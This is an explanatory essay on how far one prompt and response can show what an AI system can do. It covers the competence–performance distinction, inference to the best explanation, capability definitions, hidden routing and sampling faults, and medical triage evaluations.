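# Inferring what an AI system can do from a single prompt and response

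## Competence, performance and reasoning from an answer to its cause

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Most people who want to know what one can do try it. They type a prompt, read the response, and conclude that the program can, or cannot, do long division or make sense of a contract. An *exchange* is one prompt and the one response to it.

A belief about what an AI system can do goes well beyond the exchange it is based on. A response is a single event, whereas an ability is something a program has or lacks before and after that event. A program may answer correctly without having the ability, or incorrectly despite having it. Linguists and psychologists call what a system does its *performance* and what it can do its *competence*. Readers infer competence from performance by what philosophers call *abduction*, which is reasoning from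 an observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it.

### How a model produces a response

Software first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The *model* is a network of numerical weights, which developers set by training it on a large amount of text. The most common kind learns by next-word prediction, as Millière explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). The training procedure gives the network a run of words and adjusts it to predict the next one. When someone uses the finished model, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate step draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. This repeats until the response is complete.

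The random choice of tokens can change a model's answer. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra with probability 0.9 and Sydney with probability 0.08 (the figures are invented). If a hundred people ask, about eight will read that the capital is Sydney, and each may conclude that the model lacks a fact it gave correctly to about ninety others. An unlucky early token also affects everything after it, because the model continues from the text already there. Operators can reduce the variation with a setting that favours the most probable tokens, but someone reading a response in a chat window seldom knows the setting.

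Few users deal with a model on its own. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a language model that can act as well as write consists of a model and a "harness", the code that builds prompts, calls outside tools and processes answers. The harness may place an operator's instructions before the user's question, where the user cannot see them, and may pass a multiplication to a calculator or a question about yesterday's news to a search engine. The word *system* covers the model, hidden instructions, tools, sampling settings and interface together. Sometimes a system has an ability that its model alone lacks. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss a case in which models failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi until added steps of explicit reasoning and checking brought them to reasonable play.

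Many systems also generate intermediate reasoning before the answer, and the interface may hide it. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give a small example of how the amount of processing can change an answer. They used an experimental model that can refine its internal state over a variable number of rounds before it answers. The model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about somebody who was making lamps out of glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars. After a few rounds, it gave "jars" a higher probability than the correct answer, "glow sticks". After more rounds, "glow sticks" had the higher probability, although the weights and the question were the same.

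Reasoning time, sampling settings, tools and the exact wording of the prompt are all *background conditions*, meaning anything about an exchange that could change while the question stays the same. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question and get different answers without either making a mistake.

### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker with no lapses of memory or attention. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, but listeners do not conclude from these that the speaker doesn't know the language.

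Most readers get lost in the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", though they can work it out on paper: the students recognized a boy, and the boy pointed out a man. Chomsky held that the phrase is grammatical but hard to use, because readers must remember an unfinished clause while another begins inside it. He attributed the difficulty to memory rather than grammar because no particular rule can be written to exclude such phrases. Limiting how many times a rule applies does not work either, because the same difficulty arises when several different rules apply once each.

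The distinction need not excuse every failure, as two cases from psychology retold in Firestone (2020), *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, show. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, which could mean that they do not expect things to fall or that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore used a test that needs no hands. They showed infants objects resting on a surface and objects floating unsupported, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. In the second case, chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who picked up some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Because the failure remained after the suspected obstacle was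 removed, the case for a missing competence became stronger.

Firestone wanted the same discipline in comparisons of people with machines. The terms are hard to apply to a machine, because Chomsky defined competence as knowledge, and people disagree about whether a language model knows anything. Millière and Rathkopf avoid this problem by defining competence and performance relative to a task. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on the task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. "Ability" and "capability" can be used as plainer words for this capacity.

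Millière and Rathkopf use "fair" in that definition to mean conditions in which the mechanisms behind the competence can work without hindrance from auxiliary factors, which are things outside the competence that make a competent system fail. They also exclude lucky conditions, such as a test whose correct answers happen to be very common tokens. A tester must therefore already have some view of what the competence includes. For example, keeping track of carried digits could be counted as part of being able to multiply or as a memory burden that interferes with it. Neither answer is wrong, but the tester has to choose one before interpreting the result.

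Millière is also more cautious about the analogy. Many human lapses come from temporary conditions that an experimenter can control for, and a badly designed test of a language model is not quite the same as such a condition. Millière finds a closer parallel in networks where two internal mechanisms compete to produce the answer and the wrong one sometimes prevails. Linguists disagree about how wide the gap between competence and performance is even in humans. The distinction is still useful for judging a single answer, because that requires only the weaker claim that the two can diverge.

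Competence and performance can diverge in two ways, which Millière and Rathkopf illustrate with two students. One passes by cheating, and the other knows the subject but fails because of nerves.

| | Succeeds on this occasion | Fails on this occasion |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the competence** | A student who has learned the material passes the test | A student who has learned the material panics and fails |
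| **Lacks the competence** | A student who has learned nothing copies a neighbour and passes | An English speaker with no Mandarin cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin |

A single response shows whether the system performed well or badly, which is the column of the table, but the reader wants to know whether it has the competence, which is the row. According to Millière and Rathkopf, psychologists who study people draw conclusions about competence from both good and bad performance, while people who study language models usually do so only from bad performance, concluding that the competence is missing. They suspect that this practice comes from a reasonable wish not to attribute human qualities to machines too readily. But the table doesn't justify treating the two cases differently, since a system can perform badly despite having the competence, just as it can perform well without it.

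### From the answer to its cause

Chomsky wrote that competence is "neither presented for direct observation nor extractable from data by inductive procedures". Linguists can frame hypotheses about it and use performance as evidence for or against them. With machines, researchers can also look inside a network to see what information it encodes and whether that information affects the output. But this requires access to the weights, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, and a person with a single exchange has only the system's behaviour as evidence.

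Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the word "abduction", described this kind of reasoning in three steps, which Igor Douven sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. We observe a surprising fact, C. If a hypothesis, A, were true, C "would be a matter of course". So there is reason to suspect that A is true. For example, a system might turn a Welsh poem into good English. That would be no surprise if the system could translate Welsh, so there is reason to suspect that it can.

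"Suspect" is a suitably modest word for a single exchange. Peirce assigned abduction to forming hypotheses and left testing them to deduction and induction. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the schema cannot show where new ideas come from, because A already appears in its second line. This is a fair objection to Peirce's account of discovery, and it also means that a reasoner can apply the schema only to explanations that somebody has already thought of.

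Modern philosophers mostly use "abduction" for the later stage, at which people judge hypotheses. They also call it *inference to the best explanation*, a name that goes back to a 1965 article by Gilbert Harman. The textbook rule is to infer that the candidate explanation that best explains the evidence is true. "Best" usually means best on balance for simplicity, generality and fit with established theory, and philosophers have no settled account of any of these.

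The rule is not deductively valid, because its premises can be true and its conclusion false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Tim and Harry have ended their friendship after a terrible row, and then somebody sees them jogging together. The natural conclusion is that they have made up, but they might be former business partners who still have money matters to settle and would rather do it over their morning exercise. Anyone who learns of the partnership should drop the conclusion, even though the row and the jogging are as certain as before. Adding premises never makes a deductively valid argument invalid. Similarly, a user who admires a system's grasp of current events, and then finds out that it had a search engine, should drop the conclusion that it already knew about them.

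Deduction settles a few cases. As Lipton notes in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2000), a result that strictly contradicts a hypothesis refutes it. One wrong product refutes the claim that a system *always* multiplies correctly, but not the claim that it *can* multiply, because people who can multiply also make mistakes.

When a system that looks capable gives a wrong answer, some part of the judge's prediction was wrong, but the answer alone doesn't show which part. Astronomers faced a similar problem in the early nineteenth century, when Uranus strayed from the orbit they had predicted using Newton's theory and the assumption that there were no further planets. Either the theory or the assumption was false. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. Leverrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain the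 irregular orbit of Mercury, but that planet did not exist, and Newton's theory was at fault.

Abduction also differs from generalising over a sample. If 96 per cent of Flemish students speak both Dutch and French and Louise is a Flemish student, one can infer from the frequency alone that Louise probably speaks both. A single exchange is a sample of one, so any support for the conclusion that the system is competent must come from how well competence explains the answer compared with other possible explanations. If Harman is right that warranted generalisation from a sample is itself a special case of inference to the best explanation, a larger sample does not entirely remove the need for explanations. Two hundred correct answers make luck a poor explanation, but they still leave open whether the system worked them out or had encountered them before.

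### Three ways to get it wrong

A shoe shop gives the assistant on its website hidden instructions to discuss only orders. When a customer asks for a sonnet, the assistant replies that it cannot write poems, although the same model writes sonnets elsewhere. The customer thinks of two explanations, that the model never learned to write verse or that it misread the request. The reply is so clear that a misreading seems unlikely, so the customer concludes that the model never learned. Comparing the two explanations more carefully would not have led the customer to the right answer, because neither was true.

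Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that inference to the best explanation may select only "the best of a bad lot". Adding "none of the above" to every list of candidate explanations does little to answer him. As Dellsén shows in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, nearly any hypothesis explains more than its own denial. Suppose somebody comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. The hypothesis that there was a break-in explains all of this, while the hypothesis that there was no break-in explains none of it.

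Other repairs change the rule. Peter Lipton and Alan Musgrave required the winning explanation to be good enough as well as best, though there is no agreed standard for good enough. Theo Kuipers weakened the conclusion to say only that the winner is closer to the truth than its rivals. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, lets people use the rule only once they have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. Davey's condition seems the most practical of the three for judging AI systems. Tools, hidden instructions and sampling are familiar sources of surprise, and a judge who considers them before choosing an explanation will avoid many bad lots, though not all.

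A complete list of explanations does not help someone who misjudges how strongly each one predicts the answer. Suppose a user asks whether 391 is prime and the system correctly replies that it is not (391 is 17 times 23). The user thinks that a system with no grasp of arithmetic would probably have got this wrong, and concludes that this one can test for primes. But a system that says "not prime" to every such question would have given the same reply, and would be right for about 68 per cent of odd three-digit numbers. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an answer is if the system is competent than if it is not. Here the ratio is about one, so the reply is almost no evidence that the system can test for primes rather than always answering "not prime".

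The last mistake is to forget how plausible each explanation was before the answer arrived. Suppose someone hides a playing card and asks a chatbot to name it, and the chatbot correctly says the seven of clubs. A lucky guess is a much better explanation than telepathy, even though telepathy would make the right answer certain and a blind guess would be right only one time in fifty-two. Telepathy had almost no probability before the answer was seen (its *prior* probability), whereas lucky guesses happen every day. The same mistake is harder to notice when the hypothesis sounds sensible. If a system has added thousands of numbers correctly and then gets one sum wrong, concluding that it cannot add is nearly as bad as concluding that the chatbot is telepathic, even though an inability to add would fit the wrong answer perfectly.

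Some evidence suggests that people lean this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tania Lombrozo found in 2007 that in some situations people grossly overrate the probability of simple explanations relative to complicated ones. "It can" and "it can't" are among the simplest explanations of an answer. But in experiments Igor Douven analysed in 2016, participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to be more accurate, so a sense of what makes a good explanation has some value.

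Philosophers disagree about how an explanation's appeal should affect its probability. Van Fraassen argued that a rule giving explanation extra weight is redundant if it agrees with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. If it departs from Bayes' rule, he argued, it can commit its user to a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Defenders reply that such a rule may still reach the truth faster, which could justify the risk. Lipton proposed using explanatory considerations to help set the probabilities and Bayes' rule to update them. For someone with a single answer in hand, Lipton's proposal makes the guesswork visible, so others can dispute it.

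### The order of work

A careful judge takes the steps in an order that guards against these mistakes.

1. State the claim, including which ability it concerns and which system. A calculator is part of how a *system* multiplies, but it is a rival explanation if the claim is that the *model* can multiply, so nobody can list the rivals until the claim is fixed.
2. List what else could have produced the answer, hidden instructions and tools included, before deciding which explanation looks best.
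3. Weigh the explanations. This takes two separate judgements about each one: how plausible it was beforehand, and how probable it makes this particular answer.
4. Decide how far the result carries. A system that can test 391 for factors may or may not manage a number with thirty digits.
5. Choose the next prompt so that the explanations still in play predict different responses to it. In the case of 391, asking for the factors would have been a better question than asking whether there were any.

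## Stating which ability is claimed, and of which system

"This chatbot can add" is too vague to test. It could refer to pairs of small numbers or columns of large ones, to getting the sum right usually or always, and to a language model alone or one with a calculator attached. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), write such claims as "M is able to X", where M is a model and X is something it might do. They mean a general ability rather than an ability to do X on one occasion. For example, "Jian can hit a home run" is a different claim from "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch". People who try a chatbot usually want to know about its general ability too, even if they have seen only one response.

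### One question, one verdict

Before testing a claim about X, somebody has to turn X into questions and decide what counts as success. With two-digit addition this is easy, because each question is a pair of numbers and the model succeeds if it gives their sum. Harding and Sharadin then describe a "naive protocol", which is close to what most people do with a chatbot:

1. Choose a way of testing X, and produce one question from it.
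2. Choose some background conditions, such as the wording and the sampling settings.
3. Put the question to the model under those conditions.
4. If the model succeeds, conclude that it has the ability. If it fails, conclude that it does not.

They fault the naive protocol for ignoring reliability, confusing competence with performance, and failing to rule out coincidence. Their running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Under the naive protocol, somebody hands Kevin one forged vase and he says "forgery". A coin flip would have had an even chance of giving the same answer. To illustrate the reliability problem, they imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random, with all tokens equally likely. UNIFORM has some chance, though usually a tiny one, of producing any answer that a language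 model can produce. If it happened to produce a correct translation, the naive protocol would count it as able to translate.

How reliably M must succeed to count as able to do X depends on X. For an ability such as producing hate speech, a single success may be enough to worry about. Addition should take more than one success, but not perfection. Millière warns against what the philosopher Cameron Buckner called "anthropofabulation", judging a nonhuman system against an inflated picture of human competence. Someone who expects a network to make almost no mistakes, but ignores the mistakes of people said to have the same competence, is applying two standards for X.

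Asking many questions accounts for luck, but Kevin might also fail because the room is dark or he is distracted, even if he has the skill. The naive protocol tests him under only one set of background conditions, so it cannot distinguish a lack of skill from a need for better light. Similarly, a language model might fail a task that it could do if the prompt included a few worked examples.

Kevin might also get every vase right and still be unable to detect forgeries. He may have seen these vases before, with their labels, or he may be sorting them by condition in a batch where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Testing him on more vases from the same batch would not reveal this. Similarly, a model told to answer "57" to everything would get 23 + 34 right even if it could not add.

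### From succeeding somewhere to succeeding when it "tries"

An obvious repair is to say that M can do X if it reliably does X under *some* set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis and suspect that most people who build and test models already use it. It makes "M can't add" a much stronger claim than "M can add", which requires only one set of conditions in which M adds reliably. The claim that M can't add covers every set of conditions, including prompts that nobody has written yet.

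The orthodox analysis handles luck and bad lighting, but not coincidence. If the background conditions include a prompt that contains the answer, a model that merely copies it would "reliably add". To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin borrow an idea that philosophers have discussed since the early twentieth century, that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Because it is disputed whether a language model tries to do anything, Harding and Sharadin replace trying with a more modest condition. On their account, M can do X if, in some set of background conditions, M reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X. They use "trying" only as shorthand for M's output being best explained in this way.

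This definition of an ability includes an inference to the best explanation. They propose a two-part check so that a tester can carry out this inference. Suppose a model answers "84" to "What is 48 + 36?".

- Change something that matters to the sum, such as 48 to 49. The output should change.
- Change something that does not matter, for example by asking for "the sum of 48 and 36". The output should stay the same.

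If the model passes both parts, the tester counts the original answer as an attempt at addition. The model told to say "57" fails the part that changes the numbers.

A reply can be wrong and still count as an attempt. Suppose a different model answers "74" to both wordings, and "75" when 48 becomes 49. It passes the check but gets the sums wrong, which is evidence against its ability to add. But if the shoe-shop assistant gives the same refusal whatever poem the customer asks for, its refusal to write a sonnet is not an attempt at verse, and the tester should set it aside instead of counting it as a failure.

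The full procedure uses many questions and several sets of background conditions. The tester discards the answers that were not attempts and concludes that M can do X if, under some set of conditions, the remaining answers are reliably right. Harding and Sharadin want testers to fix the check for attempts in advance. This is sensible, since a tester who chose the check afterwards could excuse a favourite model's failures by reclassifying them as non-attempts. They also advise caution when very few answers remain, because a model that attempts X on only a narrow range of questions gives little evidence about how it would do on the rest.

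The two-part check leaves a lot to judgement, as the model that answers "74" shows. Anyone who adds 48 and 36 in columns and forgets to carry the ten will get 74, and 75 for the next pair. The model could be described as directed at adding and getting it wrong, or as directed at adding without carrying and doing so perfectly. Both descriptions pass the check, but under the first the answer counts against the ability to add, while under the second the tester should discard it. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour will always leave some room for argument about the best explanation, and that settling it may require looking inside the network. They also accept that the check does not suit every ability. In translation, for example, any change to the input may matter.

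A model that never tries is a harder case for Harding and Sharadin. Developers commonly train models on human preferences between answers, which makes the models much less likely to attempt hate speech, although an unusual prompt can often still produce it. On the conditional analysis, such a model still has the ability but rarely attempts to use it. But suppose that, after training, no prompt could produce an attempt. The model might still succeed *if* it tried, yet most people would say that it could no longer produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin amend the analysis to require that some action leading to X be practically available to the model. For a model that produces text, an action is available to the extent that the model gives some probability to text that would count as performing it.

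### What the same answer shows on different views

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a computational capacity that depends on how general and flexible the system's computations are. By this definition, a model that looks up sums in a giant table of memorised problems is not competent at addition, because the table doesn't help with new problems. A model that has learned a general method is competent, even if no human would add that way.

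The apparent conflict between this and the conditional analysis is mostly about which ability X stands for. A table could hold all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. Harding and Sharadin say that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries, and by the same reasoning a complete table can add two-digit numbers. The objection to tables was that they fail on new cases, and here there are none. If X is addition in general, the table fails on both views. It is still unsettled how wide a range of cases a mechanism must handle before it counts as general. *Representation in large language models*, a 2025 paper on what networks encode, finds a similar ambiguity in the word "robust".

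Another view is that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been further trained to follow instructions. Such a model may be unable to answer a question about a character's false belief in the format the test requires, yet still assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story than to the wrong one. On this view, the printed answer is only one sample from those probabilities, and experiments have found that measuring the answers and measuring the probabilities can give different results. Because the probabilities are a property of the network, this view suits claims about networks better than claims about products, whose users see only the sampled answer.

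All of these views treat some causes of failure as external to the competence. Recent work in developmental psychology objects that this is sometimes a mistake. When young children fail tests of whether they understand other people's beliefs, researchers often blame the children's difficulty in working out what the experimenter means. *Competence and performance revised* (2025) argues that the ability to work this out can also shape how a child's understanding of minds develops. The paper separates factors that hide a competence at a given moment from factors that affect how it develops. For a finished model, an unlucky token clearly hides a competence without altering it. A weakness in interpreting questions is less clear, because the same weakness during training could have affected what the model learned.

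One answer is enough to judge whether a model has an ability only under the naive protocol. The table gives the conclusion each view would support if a model answered "What is 48 + 36?" once, correctly or incorrectly.

| View | From "84" | From "74" |
|---|---|---|
| Naive protocol | The model can add | The model cannot add |
| Orthodox analysis | One success, which is a start on showing reliability | Very little, since other conditions might bring success |
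| Conditional analysis | Nothing firm until further prompts show that it was an attempt | Nothing firm until further prompts show that it was an attempt, and then only for these conditions |
| Competence as a general mechanism | Little, since a memorised table would also give 84 | Little, since another process may have interfered with the mechanism |
| Competence in the probabilities | 84 had some probability, perhaps not the highest | 74 had some probability, and 84 may have had more |
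| Performance factors as part of competence | No change to the other readings | Misreading the question is not automatically an excuse |

The conditional analysis is the most useful of these for judging a chatbot from outside, because the judge can use it to decide what to ask next and doesn't need access to the weights. The judge still has to say what M is.

### The network, the product and the person using it

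Harding and Sharadin take M to be the bare network and treat the software that splits text into tokens, the sampling method, the hidden instructions and the filters as background conditions. They say this choice is largely a convention. Their rule is that anything a tester holds fixed across every evaluation can reasonably count as part of M. A company that always sells its assistant with the same instructions and calculator can therefore treat the whole package as M. For someone using that assistant through a website, everything except the prompt is fixed.

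A claim about an ability can be true of a network but false of the product that contains it. If the product has a filter that blocks every harmful output, for example, it cannot produce hate speech, even though the network still can. Someone deciding whether to let schoolchildren use the product needs to know what the product can do, while someone worried about thieves copying the weights needs to know what the network can do.

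In ordinary use, people often cannot tell which M they are judging. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reported that an automatic router sent each prompt to one of four versions (regular, mini, nano and pro), with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router had been broken for part of the previous day, and that as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He promised to make it clearer which model was answering, but did not say how many answers had been affected or how much worse they were. A poor answer to a hard question that day was therefore evidence about ChatGPT on 7 August, but possibly not about the strongest model called GPT-5.

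A similar episode at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is much better documented. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

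A separate misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors in code. The last fault was in the step that picks out the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. Someone who holds that competence lies in the probabilities would be right to say that this fault left the model's competence untouched, because the network had computed the probabilities correctly and the software then discarded the result. Someone who takes M to be the product would also be right to say that the product had become worse.

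Asking again would not have reliably exposed the faults Anthropic described. The routing was "sticky", so a person whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up messages go there too. Repeating the question could then produce a second bad answer that seemed to confirm the first. With the fault in picking tokens, however, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The developer needed weeks to separate the faults from normal variation, so a user could not have done it from one answer.

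These were accidents, but the many companies that charge to run models with openly published weights also have a commercial reason to change M. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains that large models are expensive to run, so a provider can save money by quietly substituting a smaller model or a "quantised" one, which stores the same weights at lower numerical precision. This incentive does not show that any particular provider does so, and Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. A single response in a chat window cannot show whether a model has been substituted, and detecting a substitution is hard even for specialists. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that if a provider does not disclose its sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is), a slightly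 low test score could come from a high temperature or from a different model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test based on several responses at a time detected reduced precision on every kind of prompt tried for a model with four billion weights, but only on some kinds for smaller models.

The user might also be counted as part of M. Harding and Sharadin distinguish "M can do X" from "a user can do X with M", and leave the second claim for separate treatment. Research on medical advice shows that the two can differ widely. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults short descriptions of a patient at home, such as someone with a sudden severe headache. Three doctors had written ten such scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling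 an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions that led them to choose it. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told the rest to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

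When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing what to do, and the comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

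| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant mentioned further symptoms later. More was lost after the models replied. They typically suggested about two conditions, only a third of the suggestions were right, and participants were poor at picking the right ones. Inconsistent advice from the models also contributed. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very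 similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of being correct, and participants named only 1.33 on average. They were also imagining an illness rather than suffering from one. The models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would narrow or widen the gap. Even so, "GPT-4o can name the condition from a doctor's description" and "people can find out what is wrong with them by asking GPT-4o" are different claims, and the evidence in this study supported the first and counted against the second.

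Replacing the people with software does not solve the problem. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, but their results in individual scenarios were unrelated to those of the human participants. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service-style tasks, using the same AI agent. The simulated users were more cooperative and gave more information at the start, and such differences can change how often the agent succeeds. An expert who tests a chatbot with a careful, complete prompt is in some ways like a simulated user, and the result may be accurate for experts but misleading about everyone else.

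### Whether the prompt represents the ability

Once M is settled, the question put to it must still be a fair sample of X. Kevin's success with vases from the Yuan dynasty, which came before the Ming, would be evidence of his ability with Ming vases only if the two kinds, and their forgeries, were similar enough. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure its *construct validity*. Harding and Sharadin give most attention to one part of this, *ecological validity*, which is how closely a test resembles the situations in which people will rely on the ability. Whether a test is good therefore depends on what the buyer wants the model to do. A company that wants a model to sort reviews of romantic comedies into favourable and unfavourable, for example, should test it largely on such reviews.

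The standard of success can misrepresent an ability as easily as the question can. Harding and Sharadin mention a case in which GPT-4 appeared to get worse at a coding task after an update. The model had only changed how it formatted its code, and the automatic marking could not process the new format.

A dispute about medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, shows why it matters which ability is claimed, and of which system. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health product on 60 written cases in 16 versions each. The prompt required one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Of the 64 responses to emergencies, 33 (51.6 per cent) recommended care that was not urgent enough. Those 64 responses came from four cases covering two illnesses,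 and 28 of the 33 errors were about asthma. In a supplementary test on textbook emergencies such as stroke, the product made no such errors in 128 responses. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI replied that it had designed the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that a single recommendation from a single prompt did not reflect normal use.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the required letter mattered. They wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 was right 4 times out of 25 when it had to choose a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 correct answers to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both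 formats, so in this case requiring a letter made some models much less accurate but didn't affect others.

Free text does not always show a system's ability better than a letter does. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote the 60 original cases in a patient's language and tested six models on them, free-text answers to the four emergencies were marked as not urgent enough 50 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent when the models had to answer the same messages with a letter. Many of the free-text "errors" were conditional advice. For a patient with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, the models typically said to check glucose and ketone levels at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. The markers had to reduce this to one letter, and often chose C, which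 means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers judged the two of this kind safe and appropriate.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. Fraile Navarro and colleagues softened the title because each format produces a fresh response, so their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. They also tested models directly rather than ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region, so their results do not overturn a finding about that product.

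Much of the disagreement goes away once the claims are stated in full. GPT-5.2 chose the right letter for this asthma case 4 times in 25, but it recognised from the same description that the patient needed emergency care 25 times in 25. The claim that matters most to the public is that ChatGPT Health can guide a worried person to the right level of care over a conversation, and neither study tested it. To do so, Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask questions and get answers before anyone scores its advice.

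## Explaining a correct answer

A system often gives a correct answer because it is competent at the task. But it may also have guessed, copied the answer from the prompt, recalled a solution from its training data, followed a shortcut that happened to work, or called a tool. A person may also have improved the answer or picked it from many worse ones. Some of these other explanations leave traces that a reader can look for.

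### How a system can reach 57 without adding

Suppose a system answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?". The random-output program UNIFORM could also do this by luck. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and one of them is "57", its first token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. Harding and Sharadin describe a more likely kind of luck. A user tells a model to output a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34, and the model outputs 57. If it picks evenly among the eleven whole numbers, the chance of this is 1 in 11. The response doesn't show whether the system was lucky, so a reader has to use the question to judge how likely that is. A lucky answer is much more likely for a yes-or-no question than for a request for a nine-digit product.

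The prompt can also give the answer away, as it did for the model told to say "57" to everything. Real prompts usually do this less obviously. A worked example may contain the answer, the wording of a question may make only one reply seem welcome, or all but one of the listed options may be absurd. Rereading the prompt usually reveals this, unless the answer was in hidden instructions.

The two-part check for attempts detects the random reply as well as the fixed one. Writing "plus" instead of "+" will probably change the random reply, although the sum is the same. Harding and Sharadin also directly test the rival explanation that the model told to say "57" is only repeating the number in its instruction. If it is, changing that number to 61 should make the model say "61".

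A model may also recall the sum, because "23 + 34 = 57" occurs in its training data. Harding and Sharadin cite Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset for testing reasoning about cause and effect. Recall sometimes shows when a response includes details from a published version of the problem that aren't in the user's version, such as the original figures after the user has changed them. More often it doesn't show, and the reader can only estimate how likely it is that the question was already on the web.

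A shortcut is harder to spot. Someone who adds each column and never carries still gets 57 for 23 + 34, because neither column reaches ten. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem when the language model BERT was tested on whether one statement follows from another. They traced much of its high score to simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell. A reader can detect a shortcut from a single response only if it includes working that accurately shows how the system reached its answer.

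The system may have passed the sum to a calculator, which matters if the claim is about the model alone. Some interfaces show a list of links or a note that a tool is running, but Harding and Sharadin point out that others hide tool use from the user.

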